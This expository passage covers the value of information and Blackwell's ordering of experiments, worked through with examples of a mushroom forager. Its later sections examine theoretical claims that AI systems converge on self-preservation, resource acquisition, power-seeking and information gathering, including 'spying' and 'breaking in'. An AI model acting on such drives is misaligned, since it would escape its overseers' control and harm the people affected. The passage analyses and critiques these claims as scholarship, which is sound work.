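The remaining step is to show that if Y is not a garbling of X, some decision-maker would do better with Y than with X. In 1951 Blackwell proved this for problems with two states and wrote that the general case was unsolved. Sherman and Charles Stein settled the general case for experiments with finitely many results. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof of their theorem and removed that restriction.

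A modern proof for the finite case uses geometry to construct the person who prefers Y. Consider all the experiments that someone could produce by scrambling X. Each is a table of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. These points form a convex set, because anyone who has two recipes for scrambling can toss a coin to decide which to use, and this gives a point on the line between them. If Y is not a garbling of X, it lies outside the set. A flat surface, or *hyperplane*, can then separate Y from the whole set. In algebra, this means that there are numbers d(s, k), one for each state s and each result k of Y, such that

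Σ d(s, k) × Y(s, k) > Σ d(s, k) × (XM)(s, k) for every stochastic matrix M,

where each sum is over all states and results.

Suppose a person has one act for each result of Y, gets utility d(s, k) from act k in state s, and thinks all the states equally probable. If she has Y and always takes the act that matches the result, her expected utility is the left side divided by the number of states. If she has X instead, her strategy can be written as a matrix M of the probabilities that she takes each act after each result, and her expected utility is the right side divided by the same number. So she does better with Y, whatever strategy she would use with X. Börgers reaches the same conclusion through a game in which one player picks the utilities and the other picks the scrambling.

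The constructed person gives equal probability to every state, although the theorem is about all possible probabilities. This is enough because doubling the probability of a state relative to the others has the same effect on choices as doubling all the utilities in it. So if one experiment is at least as good as another for all utilities under one set of nonzero probabilities, it is at least as good under every other set. Blackwell also showed that the ordering of experiments stays the same if decision-makers judge a plan by its result in the worst state instead of by an average. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) considers agents who choose by the worst case over a set of plausible probabilities.

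### The spread of later probabilities

We can also state the condition in terms of the agent's probabilities after she sees the test result. The forager starts at 0.7. The 60 percent test moves her to about 0.78 or 0.61, and the 80 percent test moves her to about 0.90 or 0.37. Both pairs average 0.7 when weighted by the probability of each result, but the second pair is further apart.

To see why, suppose she sees only the scrambled version of the 80 percent test. It reports "edible", so her probability is 0.78. Then she finds out how the die landed and can recover the original result. This has a 77 percent chance of raising her probability to 0.90 and a 23 percent chance of lowering it to 0.37, which still averages 0.78. The original result therefore spreads out each probability the scrambled result could leave her with, without changing its average. Statisticians call this a *mean-preserving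 spread*. Blackwell's 1951 paper includes the general result that one experiment is sufficient for another exactly when the probabilities it leads to are a mean-preserving spread of those the other leads to.

The convex graph from the proof of Good's theorem shows why this matters for value. In that proof, the agent's beliefs spread out from a single point on the graph, which can't lower her expected utility. The same is true in Blackwell's theorem, where her beliefs spread out from each of the points where the worse experiment might have left them.

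In 1962 DeGroot restated the condition in terms of uncertainty. He counted any concave function of the agent's probabilities as a measure of uncertainty. The best-known example is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one experiment ranks above another exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty by at least as much on every such measure.

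Blackwell found a rule for comparing two tests when there are two states and each test has two possible results. Each result leads to a different probability, and the better test is the one whose two probabilities enclose the other test's. The 80 percent test ranks higher because its interval, from 0.37 to 0.90, contains the other test's interval, from 0.61 to 0.78.

He applied the rule to a problem about sampling. For illustration, suppose that 10 percent of a population carry a certain gene and 30 percent have a certain disease. A researcher knows that either the two are unrelated, in which case 3 percent of people have both, or 5 percent have both. She can pick people at random from any one of four groups, and check each for the other characteristic. If she starts with a probability of 0.5 that the gene and the disease are unrelated, one observation moves her to one of these figures:

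| Group sampled | Lower probability | Higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.375 | 0.583 |
| People with the disease | 0.375 | 0.519 |
| People without the disease | 0.492 | 0.583 |
| Non-carriers | 0.492 | 0.519 |

The interval for carriers contains the other three, so she should sample carriers whatever decision depends on the answer. Blackwell showed more generally that the rarest of the four groups is always the best one to sample. He also showed that if she can examine several people, taking them all from that group is at least as good as any mixture. Sampling non-carriers is the worst option for every decision-maker. The intervals for the sick and the healthy overlap, but neither contains the other, so some decision-makers should prefer to sample the sick and others the healthy.

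### Two tests without a ranking

The forager may face the same situation when choosing between two imperfect tests. Test A flags every poisonous mushroom but passes only half of the edible ones. Test B passes every edible mushroom but flags only half of the poisonous ones.

With her original utilities, deciding now has an expected utility of 1. If she uses the strict test, she eats only after a pass. Only edible mushrooms pass, and a pass has probability 0.35, so her expected utility is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 and the test is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. With the lenient test, she also eats only after a pass, and her expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 4. The lenient test is therefore worth 4 − 1 = 3, so she should choose it over the strict one.

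Now change only how bad poison is. If it costs 40 instead of 20, she won't eat the mushroom without a test, and deciding now is worth 0. The strict test still gives her 3.5, but the lenient one gives only 7 − 6 = 1. Other losses give the following values:

| Loss from poison | Value of strict test (A) | Value of lenient test (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 40 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 0 |

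The tests are equally valuable when the loss is 23⅓. At a loss of 10, the strict test is worthless to the forager because she would eat the mushroom even if the test flagged it. At a loss of 60, the lenient test is worthless to her because she would leave the mushroom even if it passed.

Neither test is a garbling of the other. A mushroom flagged by the lenient test is certainly poisonous. No scrambling of the strict test can give that certainty, because the strict test also flags some edible mushrooms. Likewise, no scrambling of the lenient test can prove that a mushroom is safe, because some poisonous mushrooms pass it. Blackwell's interval rule gives the same answer. If the forager starts with a 0.7 probability that the mushroom is safe, the strict test changes it to 0.54 or 1 and the lenient test changes it to 0 or 0.82, and neither interval contains the other.

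According to Blackwell's 1953 paper, the order for problems with two states can also be described by two kinds of error, which here are eating a poisonous mushroom and throwing away an edible one. If the forager insists on never eating poison, she can keep half the edible mushrooms with the strict test but none with the lenient one. If she insists on never throwing away an edible mushroom, she will eat half the poisonous ones with the lenient test and all of them with the strict one. One test ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every compromise between the two errors.

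A test that provides more information in Shannon's sense can be worth less to a decision-maker, because the number of bits doesn't reflect which mistakes the information would prevent. The lenient test reduces the forager's uncertainty by about 0.31 bits on average, compared with 0.23 for the strict test. Yet at a loss of 40, the strict test is worth more than three times as much to her.

Someone who wants knowledge for its own sake has the same difficulty. Philosophers often measure the accuracy of a probability with a *proper scoring rule*, a scheme of penalties under which a person expects to do best by reporting her actual probability. The squared-error fine from the earlier example is one. Pruss (2025) compared experiments by the accuracy they lead to, and found that one experiment does at least as well as another on every proper scoring rule exactly when it ranks at least as high in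 Blackwell's order. So two people who care only about accuracy can also disagree about the strict and lenient tests if they penalize errors differently.

Good's theorem therefore guarantees only limited agreement. Every expected-utility maximizer ranks each of these tests at least as high as no test, and the perfect test at least as high as either of them. But two agents can choose differently between them even if their goals differ only in how bad one outcome is. So even if many agents with different goals all want to know more, they may not want to know the same things or pay for the same experiment.

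### Three states and a fragile ranking

Disagreements become more common when there are more than two states. Blackwell gave an example with three. Suppose a mushroom may be harmless, mildly toxic or deadly, and a test comes back positive with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, respectively. A second test comes back positive with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The second test is a garbling of the first, but it would not be if its middle probability were 0.51, because garbling the first test always leaves the middle probability exactly halfway between the other two.

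The theorem implies that somebody must now prefer the second test, although it looks far worse. Suppose a person considers the three states equally likely and can take a bet that pays 2 if the mushroom is mildly toxic and loses 1 otherwise. Without a test, the bet has an expected value of 0. A positive result on the first test rules out a harmless mushroom but makes a deadly one twice as likely as a mildly toxic one, so the bet is still worth 0. It is also worth 0 after a negative result. The first test is therefore worthless to this person, while the altered second test is worth about 0.007. After a change of one percentage point, the tests can no longer be ranked the same way for every decision-maker, even though hardly anyone would have a use for the difference.

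### Attempts to rank more pairs

Many economists and statisticians have looked for orders that rank more experiments. One approach is to leave out unusual decision problems like that bet. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) describes the *Linear-Blackwell* order, which requires one experiment to be at least as good as another only for people choosing between two acts. It doesn't help in the three-state example, because taking or refusing the bet is a choice between two acts.

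Chen's second order, *Posterior-Mean*, places the states on a scale, for example from harmless to deadly. It covers only choices in which one act is better up to some point on the scale and the other is better beyond it. Eating or leaving a mushroom is such a choice, but the bet isn't, because it wins in the middle and loses at both ends. In this order, the test that is positive never, half the time or always does rank above the altered second test. With only two states, both of Chen's orders coincide with Blackwell's, so neither ranks the strict and lenient tests.

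Other orders keep all the decision problems but guarantee less. Suppose the forager can use a test that comes back blank for half of all mushrooms, edible and poisonous alike, and is right 90 percent of the time when it gives a result. Blackwell's order doesn't rank this test against the 80 percent test. At a loss of 20, the test with blanks is worth 2.35 to her and the 80 percent test is worth 3.4. At a loss of 150, the test with blanks is worth 0.9 and the 80 percent test is worth nothing, because she wouldn't risk eating a mushroom even if that test said it was edible.

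In *Weighted Garbling*, Kim and Obara (2026) rank the 90 percent test higher. Before scrambling an experiment, they can make some results more frequent and others less frequent by multiplying each result's probability by a weight, as long as that weight is the same in every state. For the 90 percent test, we can multiply the probability of the informative results by 1.5 and that of a blank by 0.5, so the test is blank only a quarter of the time. If we then replace each blank with a coin toss, the test is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as the 80 percent test.

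This ranking guarantees that the higher-ranked experiment has at least a certain share of the other's value in every decision problem. The share is 1 divided by the largest weight, with the weights chosen to make that largest weight as small as possible. Here the largest weight is 1.5, so the 90 percent test is always worth at least two-thirds as much as the 80 percent test. The 80 percent test has no such guarantee relative to the 90 percent test, as the case with a loss of 150 shows. A person choosing a test for a single mushroom may still do better with the lower-ranked one, so this order can't replace Blackwell's as a guide to what everyone should prefer.

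Kim and Obara found a stronger guarantee for agents who can repeat an experiment many times on a changing state before making one final choice. They compare such an agent to an employer who interviews applicants one after another until she hires somebody. If one set of interview questions ranks above another in their order, it leads to a better hire on average once the pool of applicants is large enough. A rare but very revealing answer is useful to this employer because she can wait for it. For two states, their order compares only the most extreme probabilities an experiment can produce, so it is easy to check. But the strict test can produce a higher probability than the lenient one and can't produce one as low, so the order still doesn't rank them.

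Even when the state stays the same, two experiments can be unranked when each is run once but ranked when each is run twice independently. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether this was possible, and Stein found that it was, as Tamuz (2026) recounts in *The Value and Cost of Information*. Tamuz and three colleagues later found a condition for one experiment to rank above another once both have been run enough times. It applies when there are two states and a limit on how strongly any result can favor one state over the other. Each of the *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how different an experiment's results are in the two states, must be larger for the better experiment.

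The strict and lenient tests fall outside this condition because each has a result that proves something. Repeating them doesn't produce a ranking either. After any number of independent runs, the strict test still can't prove that a mushroom is poisonous, and the lenient test can't prove that it is edible. Suppose the forager runs the strict test ten times and eats if at least one result is a pass, or runs the lenient test ten times and eats only if every result is a pass. Either method is nearly as good as a perfect test because she will rarely make a mistake, but she should still choose the lenient test if the loss from poisoning is less than 23⅓ and the strict test if it is more.

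## The later claim that almost any goal favors acquiring knowledge

Good and Blackwell considered every possible goal to find conclusions that hold for all of them. From 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence considered the same range of goals to predict what a capable machine would do when its ultimate goal is unknown. They predicted, among other things, that it would try to learn.

### Omohundro's drives

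In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. They include a system's drives to model its own operation and to improve itself.

He explained why in a short conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He took an intelligent system to be one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and said he didn't care what the goal was. Such a system can change its own software. If it finds a way to learn faster, it will perform better for as long as it exists. But a faulty change might alter its goals, and that damage would also last. So it has reason to study itself before it changes anything, and Omohundro concluded that virtually every system will have "a strong drive to model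 itself very carefully".

The argument for learning faster depends on how long the agent expects to keep pursuing its goal. Suppose the forager can take a course that lowers her utility by 50 units, after which she will never misidentify a mushroom. Knowing for certain whether a mushroom like hers is edible is worth 6 units. She should skip the course if she expects to find eight such mushrooms in her life, and take it if she expects to find a hundred. The argument for self-knowledge is narrower. It applies only to systems that can rewrite themselves, and it gives them a reason to study themselves but not necessarily anything else.

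Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the claim to information about the outside world. His example is a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. He wrote that systems in general will be motivated to get information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". Most of these methods get information from someone who already has it, whereas Good's theorem covers a lone agent examining evidence.

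Omohundro based all this on the expected utility theorem. As he stated it in the talk, any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for all such weaknesses in itself and remove them, if that does not take too many resources. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. If machines have no strong reason to become expected-utility maximizers, the theorem is little help in predicting how they will behave.

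### Bostrom's version and its footnote

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), turned Omohundro's list into a general thesis about instrumental convergence. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. On cognitive enhancement, he wrote that better reasoning leads to better decisions, and that for similar reasons agents "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information".

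Bostrom did not claim that agents will value every kind of knowledge. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, so an agent may do with less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He was also less confident than Omohundro that agents will remove every inconsistency in their beliefs, because a few inconsistencies do little harm to an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers who would exploit them. He thought the case for cognitive enhancement was strongest for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, which would let it shape the future as it preferred.

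In a footnote to the sentence about information (note 12), Bostrom defines the value of information in the usual way. He infers that it is never negative, and that it is zero for someone who knows the information will never affect any decision. This is Good's conclusion, although Bostrom cites an AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig instead of Good.

The footnote does not fully support the sentence it is attached to, because information whose value is never negative could still have zero value. Bostrom also needs information to have positive value in many cases, and he thinks it does because better decisions usually make success more likely. That is plausible, but it is an observation about the world and does not follow from the theorem.

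According to the same footnote, these models depend on idealizations that often fail, including the assumptions that knowledge has no final value and that agents are not transparent to each other. The first can fail in either direction. A mycologist enjoys knowing what a mushroom is, while someone halfway through a detective novel is worse off if a friend tells him the ending. The second fails if a robber can tell whether a witness has seen his face, since the witness may then be safer for not having looked. In the cases of the novel and the robber, learning itself makes the outcome worse, so the evidence is not free in the sense Good's theorem requires. Neither case is therefore a counterexample to the theorem, but both show that evidence can be harmful even when nobody charges for it.

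Another of Bostrom's footnotes gives an example of how a modest goal can still lead an agent to seek information. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips, and has made them, can still check repeatedly that it counted correctly and that each paperclip meets the specifications. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something is wrong with the batch, and each check independently detects 90 percent of faults, which the agent can then repair. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. These gains never reach zero, so, as Bostrom pointed out, an agent with nothing better to do would keep checking forever. If each check had even a slight downside for the agent, it would soon stop.

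### The same argument applied to resources

Good's proof and the convergence claim share a step. The forager can't expect to lose by seeing a test result, because she can always act as if she hadn't seen it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes the same argument about resources, which it calls "never detrimental" because they only give an agent more freedom of action, and the agent can leave them unused.

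Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, and the resources it has determine which actions are available. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final states of the regions. Some regions contain what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and produces more. Their everyday example is building solar panels, which takes energy but later repays it. They proved three theorems about a region whose final state makes no difference to the agent's utility, or only a limited difference:

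1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy gathers resources there.
2. If those resources would also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy gathers resources there.
3. The same is true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

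These correspond closely to the facts that free evidence is never worth refusing, that evidence is worth having if it could improve the agent's choice, and that it is worth paying for if the gain exceeds the price.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather such resources. But the second and third theorems apply only if the resources would improve the agent's best result, and that depends on what the agent wants. The theorems don't establish how many goals meet that condition, so "most" is an informal judgment, as it is in Bostrom's thesis.

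The model also leaves out acquiring knowledge. The paper says that assuming literal maximization is "tantamount to assuming that the system is more or less omniscient", and it leaves to future research whether a more limited agent would have incentives to gain computing power or learn difficult logical truths. In its toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to reverse another bit. As long as enough zeros remain elsewhere, it destroys nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. But it always knows which bits are zeros. If one bit in a region it cares about were hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, reversing it blindly would gain nothing on average. Looking first and reversing only a 0 would gain half a 1 on average, so the agent would have a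 reason to look as well as to gather energy.

Their model predicts that a powerful agent will trade with others only while trade brings in more than force would. Good's theorem makes no such prediction, because the forager has no rivals. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), citing earlier work by Skyrms, notes that the theorem's guarantee can fail in strategic settings, where an agent's acts change the probabilities of the states.

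### Counting goals

A claim about "almost any goal" needs a way to count goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He considers an expected-utility maximizer whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw must not favor any outcome over another, must give some chance to every region of possible utility functions, and must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The agent breaks ties at random. Tarsney calls something a weakly convergent instrumental goal if this agent is at least as likely to choose it as to reject it. The goal is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than to reject it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

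Tarsney then considers which lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. Without a test, the forager can accept a 70 percent chance of a meal and a 30 percent chance of poisoning, or she can go without a meal. She can also toss a coin to decide. With the 80 percent test, she keeps these lotteries and gains others, such as a 56 percent chance of a meal with only a 6 percent chance of poisoning. In general, free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore the result. Tarsney notes that this is closely related to Good's theorem, and infers that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal, at least in the weak sense. If the information adds a lottery, acquiring it is strictly convergent.

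Tarsney's proof of the strict case uses the same geometry as the harder half of Blackwell's theorem. It shows that if a lottery lies outside the set of lotteries an agent already has, some possible agent would prefer it to everything in the set. Blackwell needed only one such agent, but Tarsney observes that any agent with utilities close enough to that one's would also prefer the new lottery. These agents' utility functions make up a region of the possible ones, so the random agent has some chance of being one of them.

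This chance can be small, however. The forager's problem has three outcomes: a meal, poisoning and nothing. A perfect test is useful only to someone who ranks "nothing" between the other two. Anyone who ranks "nothing" last will eat the mushroom whatever the test shows, and anyone who ranks it first will leave it. If no two outcomes tie, a random agent is equally likely to rank "nothing" first, second or third, so even perfect knowledge is useless to two-thirds of random agents. The 80 percent test is useful to fewer still, about 18 percent if each outcome's utility is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The other 82 percent would toss a coin to decide whether to take the test, so a random agent accepts it about 59 percent of the time. That satisfies Tarsney's strict sense of convergence, but it is far from "almost any goal".

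The share of random agents that benefit from a test rises with the number of options they have. Suppose an agent can choose among several acts, and each act has a different outcome in each of two states. A perfect test is worthless only if one act is best in both states. With random utilities and no ties, the probability of this is 1 divided by the number of acts, so the test is useful to half of random agents when there are two acts and to 90 percent when there are ten. The share is even higher with more states. This is probably the best mathematical support for the claim that knowledge helps with almost any goal, because agents in the real world usually have many options.

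But the calculation also assumes that a person's utilities for different outcomes are unrelated. An artist who only wants to sketch the mushroom assigns the same utility to sketching an edible one and sketching a poisonous one. If utilities are sampled independently, such a person almost never appears, because her two utilities would have to match exactly. Yet people with limited interests are common, and any given fact is irrelevant to most of them. A different way of sampling goals could make the artist as common as the forager. So the share of goals that favor learning a fact depends partly on how goals are sampled, and Tarsney's conditions leave much of that choice open.

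Free information also can't be absolutely convergent if the agent can already guarantee some outcome. The forager can always go without a meal, and no test would help an agent who wants that most. Tarsney draws a similar distinction about taking risks to reach a situation. If the situation merely adds some lotteries, a random agent may be willing to take a small risk to reach it. The agent will almost certainly do so only if the situation improves on the old lotteries in every direction.

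Tarsney acknowledges that information is "never or almost never literally free" and that most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He still thinks the idealized result is informative, much as results about infinitely repeated games are informative though nobody plays a game forever. He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. Blackwell's order has the same limitation for much the same reason. The strict and lenient mushroom tests each make possible a lottery that the other doesn't, so someone who knows nothing about the forager's goals can't predict which test she will choose.

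### Whether the theorems influenced the claim

Good published his theorem more than forty years before Bostrom published his thesis, and the theorem contains part of the reasoning Bostrom needed. Good therefore anticipated the thesis, but this does not show that Bostrom or Omohundro got the idea from him.

The documented link between value-of-information theory and Bostrom's paper runs through engineering. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the American engineer Ronald Howard argued that Shannon's measure of information was inadequate for decisions because it does not account for what is at stake, and he calculated what a decision-maker should pay to remove an uncertainty. Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses Howard's term, "information value theory", for the subject. Bostrom cites the 2010 edition in note 12, but his reference list has no entry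 for Howard, Good or Blackwell.

The abstract of Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) instead traces the architecture that self-improving systems converge on to John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Good also relied on expected utility, in Savage's form, so the two arguments have a common background. But in his talk, Omohundro argued from lasting improvements in performance, without calculating the value of information.

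Good himself could have connected his theorem to artificial intelligence. In 1965, two years before his note on total evidence, he published an article about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any human at every intellectual activity and could design even better machines. There is no known evidence that he combined this idea with his theorem to predict that machines would seek knowledge. The entry for artificial intelligence in the *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003) lists topics such as creativity, hypothesis formulation and social implications, but not the value of evidence. This omission is only weak evidence that he never made the connection, because the index leaves out the papers reprinted in his collection *Good Thinking*.

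The entry does refer readers to chess and to "dynamic probability", Good's term for a probability that changes through thinking alone. These subjects come close to linking Good's theorem with the claim that almost any goal favors knowledge, since a chess program has to decide whether further analysis is worth the time. But that decision concerns one machine with a known goal. By 2025 Tarsney had made the link explicit, citing Good's theorem to support the claim that seeking information is instrumentally convergent.

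### Agents with nothing to learn

The best-known theorems about convergence are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019; final version published 2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of situations. At each step, the agent sees which situation it is in and chooses an action, and the situation and action together determine how probable each next situation is. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward over time as possible.

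Turner and colleagues measured the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. They found that situations with more options have more power, and that optimal policies tend to keep options open. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive for at least one more step, according to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In that paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results beyond Markov decision processes.

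The agent in the 2021 theorems has no reason to look for information, because it always sees its situation and already has the best policy. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) describes a *partially observable* process, where the agent gets only incomplete clues about its situation. The agent has to act on the probabilities it assigns to the possible situations, based on everything it has done and observed so far. Evidence can be valuable there, but the 2021 theorems don't cover such processes.

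Turner's measure of power resembles the value of learning first because both average the best an agent could do, the former over reward functions and the latter over test results. But the forager takes her average because she doesn't know whether the mushroom is edible. The agent in Turner's theorems knows its own reward function, and the average reflects an outside observer's uncertainty about it. So these theorems can show that most reward functions favor keeping options open without showing that any agent would benefit from learning something.

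The two kinds of average coincide when an agent is unsure about its own reward function. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a proposition that the value of reward information is non-negative, which is Good's inequality with the agent's goal as the unknown. An agent that is unsure of its goal may have reason to learn from people what that goal should be. In the off-switch game, this idea explains why a machine might let a person turn it off.

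### What competence at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Performing well enough means staying within a set distance of the best possible performance, a limit called a *regret bound*. The model approximates the probability of each next situation after each action. Richens and colleagues also showed how to recover the model from the agent's policy.

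A simplified example shows how choices can reveal a model. Suppose an agent will attempt some action ten times and must first commit to one of two goals, either to succeed more than five times or to succeed five times or fewer. A competent agent will choose the more likely one. An observer can repeat the question with other numbers in place of five and see where the agent switches, which gives the success rate to within about a tenth, or about a hundredth if there are a hundred attempts. In the theorem too, the error decreases as the agent's goals become more complex. It also decreases as the agent performs better, since a weaker agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely.

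By contrast, an observer can infer little from a single decision. If the forager eats her mushroom without a test, an observer who knows her utilities can infer only that she considers it at least 2/3 likely to be edible. She doesn't need a more precise probability to make that decision well. An agent that has to succeed at many goals does, because for some of them a small difference in probability changes the best choice.

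The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't establish Bostrom's thesis, which concerns many possible agents, each with its own final goal, and predicts that they will seek knowledge. The theorem concerns one agent that can achieve many goals, and it implies that the agent already has the knowledge. A system that learned entirely from records that other people collected could meet the theorem's conditions without ever having chosen to make an observation. The theorem does give a developer who wants a broadly capable system a reason to expect it to contain a model of its environment, whether or not the developer sets out to build one.

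The original result assumed that the agent fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. Agents that choose partly at random must also have learned a representation of their environment, but an observer can recover only a less accurate estimate of it from their choices. The paper also shows that agents with a narrower range of goals than the original theorem required contain enough information to compute a model.

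How much knowledge this involves depends on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, from learned simulators to video generators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. A world model also doesn't have to represent every aspect of the environment, so an agent can satisfy these theorems while remaining ignorant of anything that makes no difference to its goals.

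*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), part of the literature on supervising AI agents, includes a version of Good's inequality for software agents that act on partial information. Under this version, extra information can't reduce the value an optimal decision-maker can attain. The paper therefore asks whether the additional value of any particular piece of information exceeds its costs and risks.

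## When information is worth its cost, and when it is worth nothing

Good's theorem shows that free evidence never has negative value. Anyone who must spend money or time, or take a risk, to get evidence needs to know how much it is worth, and often it is worth nothing. The forager's test, for example, is worth nothing to her unless it is right more than about 54 percent of the time. She would lose nothing by accepting a free test that is right 53 percent of the time, but it would not be worth walking across a field to get.

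A more serious mistake can make an imperfect test worthless. Suppose the loss from eating poison is 200 instead of 20. Without a test, she now leaves the mushroom. An "edible" result from the 80 percent test raises her probability that it is edible to 0.90, but she needs more than 0.95 before eating is worth the risk. She therefore leaves it whatever the result, and the test's value falls from 3.4 to zero. The value of a perfect test rises from 6 to 7.

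### Results that would not change the act

De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has positive value exactly when it has some chance of moving an agent's beliefs outside the *confidence set*, which contains all the probabilities at which every act that is best now would still be best. When the loss from poison is 20, the forager's confidence set runs from 2/3 to 1, because she eats the mushroom at any probability of its being safe in that range. When the loss is 200, the set runs from 0 to about 0.95.

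They also prove that the value of information is at most a constant times the expected distance by which it moves the agent's beliefs outside the set. For the forager with a loss of 20, the value equals this bound, and the constant is 30, the difference between her utilities for eating an edible mushroom and a poisonous one. The 80 percent test has a 38 percent chance of lowering her probability that the mushroom is edible to about 0.298 below 2/3, so the test is worth about 0.38 × 0.298 × 30 = 3.4.

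So even evidence that sometimes proves something can be worthless. Suppose one in ten edible mushrooms has a white ring, and no poisonous one does. If she finds a ring, she is certain that the mushroom is safe. If she doesn't, her probability that it is safe falls only to 0.68, which is still high enough for her to eat it. Since she eats it either way, looking for the ring can't improve her choice.

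### The ceiling

At the original loss of 20, a perfect test is worth 6 to the forager, because deciding now carries a 30 percent chance of losing 20. No other test can be worth more, since every other test is a garbling of the perfect one. If a laboratory charges 6.5 for a test, she can decline without asking how accurate it is.

The ceiling on the information's value is low when the agent is unlikely to be wrong or when being wrong does little harm. This ceiling is for a single decision, so if one fact would settle the same choice for a hundred mushrooms, the ceiling for that fact is 600.

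### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, meaning that its value per unit shrinks to zero as the amount does. So if a larger amount is worth something, its value must rise faster than the amount over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and examines its conditions.

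Let θ measure the quality of an experiment, with θ = 0 for an uninformative one, and suppose there are finitely many states and results. The theorem requires the probability of each result in each state to change smoothly as θ rises from 0. It also requires the agent's best responses to all the results to approach the same act, a*, as θ falls to 0. Near θ = 0, then, she does almost the same thing whatever the result. Her small adjustments to the act add almost nothing, because a slight change to the best act barely affects expected utility. Making one result more likely and another less likely also adds almost nothing, because she responds to both in nearly the same way. If q′(k given s) is the rate at which the probability of result k in state s changes with θ, the marginal value at θ = 0 is

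Σₛ P(s) × u(a*, s) × Σₖ q′(k given s) = 0

The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of the results always add up to 1, so an increase in one requires an equal decrease in the others.

De Lara and Gossner distinguish three kinds of agent here. A *confident* agent has a best act that small changes in probability don't affect. An *undecided* agent is indifferent between two acts. A *flexible* agent can adjust her act slightly whenever her probability changes slightly. The forager is confident at a probability of 0.7, and she would be undecided at 2/3. She would be flexible if, as in an earlier example, someone fined her the square of the error in her stated probability. Weak tests have these values for her in each case:

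| Accuracy of test | Confident | Undecided | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.00007 |
| 52% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.00028 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.0071 |

For the undecided forager, a test's value is proportional to how far its accuracy exceeds 50 percent, so the first small amount of information does have positive marginal value. For the flexible forager, value grows roughly with the square of that excess, so the 60 percent test is worth about a hundred times as much as the 51 percent test. De Lara and Gossner find the same pattern in insurance. A slightly better estimate of the risk is most valuable to somebody who can't decide whether to insure, worth a little to somebody who is already buying insurance and only has to choose how much, and worthless to somebody who is clearly better off uninsured.

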